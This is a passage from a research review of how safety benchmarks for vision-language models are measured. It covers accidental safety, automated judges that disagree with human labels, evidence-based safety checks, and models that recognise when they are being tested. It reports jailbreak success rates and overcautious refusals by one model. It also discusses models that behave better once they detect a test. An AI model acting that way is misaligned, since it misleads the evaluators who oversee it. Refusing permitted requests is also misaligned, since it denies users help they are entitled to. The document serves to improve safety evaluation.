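The gap between Idefics3 and InternVL2 is small enough to be due to chance on either measure. The difference between Qwen2-VL and MiniCPM-V is more convincing. They gave the same number of unsafe responses, but Qwen2-VL's adjusted rate is almost twice as high.

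The adjusted rate depends on what counts as understanding. Röttger and colleagues deliberately class a bare "I can't assist with that" as safe, although it doesn't show that the model understood the picture. Bare refusals made up 24% of Qwen2-VL's responses, and excluding them raises its adjusted rate to 32%. Without them, InternVL2 and Idefics3 both have an adjusted rate of 7.9%, which removes the reversal.

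The adjustment also leaves each model with a different set of prompts, and a model that understands only the simplest ones may get an easier test. It would be fairer to ask each model separately what the picture shows, then compare the models only on prompts that all of them understood. The ordinary rate is still right for estimating how often today's users receive unsafe responses. The adjusted rate is more useful for guessing what would happen if a model's understanding improved but its caution didn't.

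Accidental safety can also distort comparisons within a single model. Röttger and colleagues translated all 400 prompts into ten languages and tested MiniCPM-V on half of them in each language. The model gave unsafe responses to 3.0% of the prompts in both English and Arabic. However, 82.0% of its Arabic responses were safe by accident, compared with 5.0% of its English ones. Excluding those responses, the unsafe rates are 16.7% in Arabic and 3.2% in English, though the Arabic figure comes from only 36 prompts. Training that damages a model's understanding could make it look safer in the same way.

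Models that misunderstand a harmful request can look safe, which can hide or even reverse a safety gap between open and closed models. In *UniSAFE*, Lee, Cho and colleagues (2026) tested models that generate images as well as text. In one task, the models had to combine two harmless pictures into a harmful one. The attack success rate averaged 27.6% for three open models and 39.2% for GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5. The researchers suspect that the open models often produced something harmless because they failed to follow the instructions. They didn't test this directly, but the open models' outputs were also less often severely harmful.

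Results from the same study on tasks with text output fit this explanation. The open model Show-o scored 27.4% on MMMU, a multiple-choice test of university-level questions about images, close to the score expected from guessing. Its attack success rate on questions about pictures was 5.3%, compared with 39.9% for its successor, Show-o2. Better understanding may explain part of the increase, but Show-o2 also has a different language model, so it may simply be less cautious.

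### How judges' mistakes change the results

Röttger and colleagues used their human labels to check eight automated judges. A judge's precision is the share of responses it flags that people also labelled unsafe, and its recall is the share of unsafe responses that it flags. Together they determine the rate a judge would report:

reported rate = true rate × recall / precision

People labelled about 4.5% of the 4,000 responses unsafe. The last column applies the formula to that figure.

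| Judge | Precision | Recall | Rate it would report |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.19 | 0.91 | 22% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.53 | 0.68 | 5.8% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.52 | 0.52 | 4.5% |
| Llama 3.2 Vision 90B | 0.57 | 0.20 | 1.6% |
| Llama Guard 3 Vision | 0.55 | 0.20 | 1.6% |

Researchers who used GPT-4o as the judge would report about 13 times as many unsafe responses as those who used Llama Guard. Those who used Claude would report the right total, but only because Claude wrongly flagged about as many safe responses as it missed unsafe ones. Those errors might not cancel out on another model's responses.

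#### Judging responses to attacks

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) tested judges on text responses to attacks, which can be garbled or only superficially harmful. Its authors used 100 harmful requests, five types of attack and four open language models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. One judge flagged 6,642 responses as harmful, and people then rated these from 1 (a clear refusal) to 5 (full compliance), with 3 or more counting as harmful. Only 1,437 of them, or 22%, were harmful by that standard. (The paper prints the percentages for harmful and harmless responses the wrong way round.)

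Four other judges then labelled a balanced selection of these responses, on which guessing would score 50%. The paper gives their average accuracy as 57% in one place and 53% in another. Accuracy also varied with the model and the attack. The judges were sometimes almost unanimous when they were wrong, so a majority vote didn't solve the problem.

People labelled only responses that one judge had already flagged as harmful. The harmless ones were therefore unusually easy to mistake for harmful ones, and the test left out the many plain refusals that judges find easy, so these figures don't show that judges are close to guessing on ordinary benchmarks. The result applies mainly to attacks that make many attempts and are counted as successful if any response is flagged. One such attack, which made up to 10,000 attempts per request, had the highest reported success rate in one comparison but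 the lowest after a correction for false alarms.

The correction multiplies the reported rate by the judge's precision. If a judge reports success on 60% of requests and half of the responses it flags are harmful, the corrected rate is 30%. This doesn't account for harmful responses the judge missed. *A Coin Flip for Safety* also recommends collecting several flagged responses for each request instead of stopping at the first. Its other remedy, ReliableBench, keeps the 41 requests on which judges were most accurate and raises their average accuracy to 70%. This selection makes the measurements more reliable but leaves out harms that are hard to judge.

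#### Changing only the judge's instructions

Zhang (2026), in *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, used Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the judge and gave it 12 versions of its instructions, all with the same definition of harm. The judge labelled the responses of six language models to 400 text requests. The share of DeepSeek V3's responses labelled harmful ranged from 13.3% to 37.5% depending on the instructions, while GPT-4.1's share varied by only 2.1 percentage points. Most of the variation came from differences in the wording of the instructions rather than in the procedure they told the judge to follow.

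Copyright requests account for much of this sensitivity. Their rate varied by 39.6 points across the 12 versions, while no other category's rate varied by more than 5.4. A benchmark limited to physically dangerous requests might be much more stable. The study has no human labels, so it can't show which instructions were best.

The wording of the judge's instructions had little effect on the ranking of the safest and least safe models but often changed the order in between. Under one version, 5.8% of Claude Sonnet's responses were judged harmful, compared with 7.9% for the open-weight GLM-5. Under another, the order reversed, with 16.8% for Claude Sonnet and 15.0% for GLM-5. Small gaps between open and closed models may therefore depend on how the instructions are worded. Zhang suggests publishing the exact instructions and reporting the range of results across several versions.

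#### Judging responses to images

Checks with image inputs also found sizeable errors, in both directions:

- *Reading Scene States* (2026) compared GPT-4o Mini with three people on 50 responses from InternVL3.5-8B. They agreed on 92%, but the attack success rate was 72% according to the judge and 80% according to the people. All four disagreements must therefore have gone the same way.
- In *Structured Visual Narratives Undermine Safety Alignment in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026), 20 models gave 1,435 responses to harmless prompts. Automated judges flagged 352 of them, about 7.8 times as many as people did.
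- In *MUSE* (2026), a judge caught 94% of the responses that people labelled as full compliance, but only 58% of the responses it put in that category belonged there.

A judge can also favour particular developers. *Multimodal Safety Evaluation of Vision-Language Models in Japanese* (2026) found that GPT-4o rated GPT-5's responses 0.85 points higher than people did, while it rated open models accurately or too strictly. Gemini 3 rated every model too leniently. Giving the judge the image improved its accuracy, but the study concludes that judges can't replace people.

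In *UniSAFE*, the choice of judge changed the gap between open and closed models on the picture-combining task. The open models' attack success rate was 21 points below that of the closed systems with Gemini 2.5 Pro as the judge, and 6 points below with GPT-5 Nano. Both judges' average ratings correlated at about 0.95 with human ratings, but a judge's ratings can correlate highly with human ratings and still be consistently higher or lower than them.

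A judge that makes the same errors before and after a change to a model may still measure the difference fairly well. That is less likely if the change affects how the model writes, for example if a defence makes it produce gibberish. Researchers therefore need to check judges against human labels separately for each model and condition they compare.

### Checking the reasons for a safe response

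*EviSafe* tries to address leakage and accidental safety by testing whether a model responds safely for the right reason. Each of its 1,181 scenarios has a reference answer giving the correct decision and the evidence for it in the text and the picture. The model first responds as it would to a user. It then receives the same input with instructions to report the evidence of danger and the appropriate response. Finally, it responds to altered versions of the scenario, most of which change the wording, the text in the picture or an object. For instance, if the dangerous object is removed, a model that refused because of it should now help.

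The judge, GPT-5.4, compares all this with the reference answer. In a check of 200 records, it agreed with people on 92.5% of decisions and 84.3% of evidence labels. Across the eleven models, 29.8% of records had the right decision without adequate evidence, and only 9.8% had both.

| Model | Harmful requests answered | Correct decisions | Correct decisions with usable evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
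| Qwen3-VL-4B (open) | 32.0% | 52.8% | 18.7% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B (open) | 38.7% | 51.9% | 25.6% |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B (open) | 67.7% | 27.6% | 6.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (closed) | 20.7% | 41.5% | 26.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (closed) | 54.0% | 44.0% | 29.3% |

The small open model Qwen3-VL-4B made the most correct decisions, but Gemini and Claude more often supported their decisions with usable evidence. Claude answered the fewest harmful requests, partly because it was overcautious. The judge classed 29.6% of Claude's records as refusing too much.

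The altered scenarios show whether a model stops treating a scenario as unsafe once the danger is gone. Among the scenarios changed from unsafe to safe, Claude treated 77.9% of the originals as unsafe, and stopped doing so for 74.9% of those after the change. LLaVA-OneVision treated only 31.5% of the originals as unsafe, but stopped doing so for 96.6% of those.

This method still depends heavily on GPT-5.4, which wrote most of the reference evidence and judged the responses. It judged them without seeing the pictures, so it couldn't correct mistakes in the reference evidence. The evidence a model reports may also not be the real reason for its response, which is why the altered scenarios matter. The comparison with closed systems is also flawed because *EviSafe* left out scenarios with failed or unreadable responses, including 149 of the 1,181 for Gemini. If Google's filters blocked some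 of those requests, the results understate the safety of the product.

### Models that recognise a test

Developers of frontier models report that their models sometimes recognise tests. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) cites Anthropic's figures for Claude Sonnet 4.5, which mentioned in its reasoning that it might be in a test 20% of the time early in training and 80% later. A model that behaves better when it recognises a test will look safer than it is. A model can also look less safe than it is, if it decides that a simulated action has no consequences and so takes less care.

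To measure whether models can tell tests from real use, the researchers gave 12 models 746 records of conversations and coding sessions, some from each. Each model answered several questions about whether a record came from a test. The researchers scored each model by the chance that it rated a random test record as more likely to be a test than a random real one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, and newer closed models did better than older ones from the same company. This shows that the models can tell the difference when asked, but not that they think about it unprompted or act on it.

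There is also evidence from the internal activity of open language models. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found that simple classifiers could use this activity to tell test prompts from real ones in all six models it studied, with scores above 0.7 on the same scale. *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025) found that this signal grows stronger with model size in four families. *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models* (2026) looked for it in 11 models from the Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2 and Llama 3.2 families.

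All of this work uses text. No published study seems to have measured whether models recognise that they are being tested when given image inputs, either in closed systems or in the small open vision-language models that safety researchers use most. Qwen2.5-VL may have inherited some of this ability from its Qwen2.5 backbone, but vision-language adaptation could have changed it.

Existing evidence suggests that this fault is most likely to distort comparisons between small open models and large closed systems, because the ability seems to be stronger in larger and newer models. It could affect comparisons between open models of different sizes for the same reason. A single model's results could also differ between an obviously artificial test and a realistic one. But nobody knows how large these effects are for requests with images, or whether they make the larger models look safer or less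 safe.

Researchers could adapt the method of Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues to images, but would need to choose the pictures carefully. In the original study, the model that wrote the responses accounted for 11.25% of the variation in how test-like the real records seemed. The source of a picture could have a similar effect. If the test pictures came from an image generator and the real ones from users' phones, a model could separate them by style without recognising a test. A fair study would use ordinary photographs for both, such as those in *MSTS*, and compare the same model's responses to matched requests that it does and doesn't take for a test.
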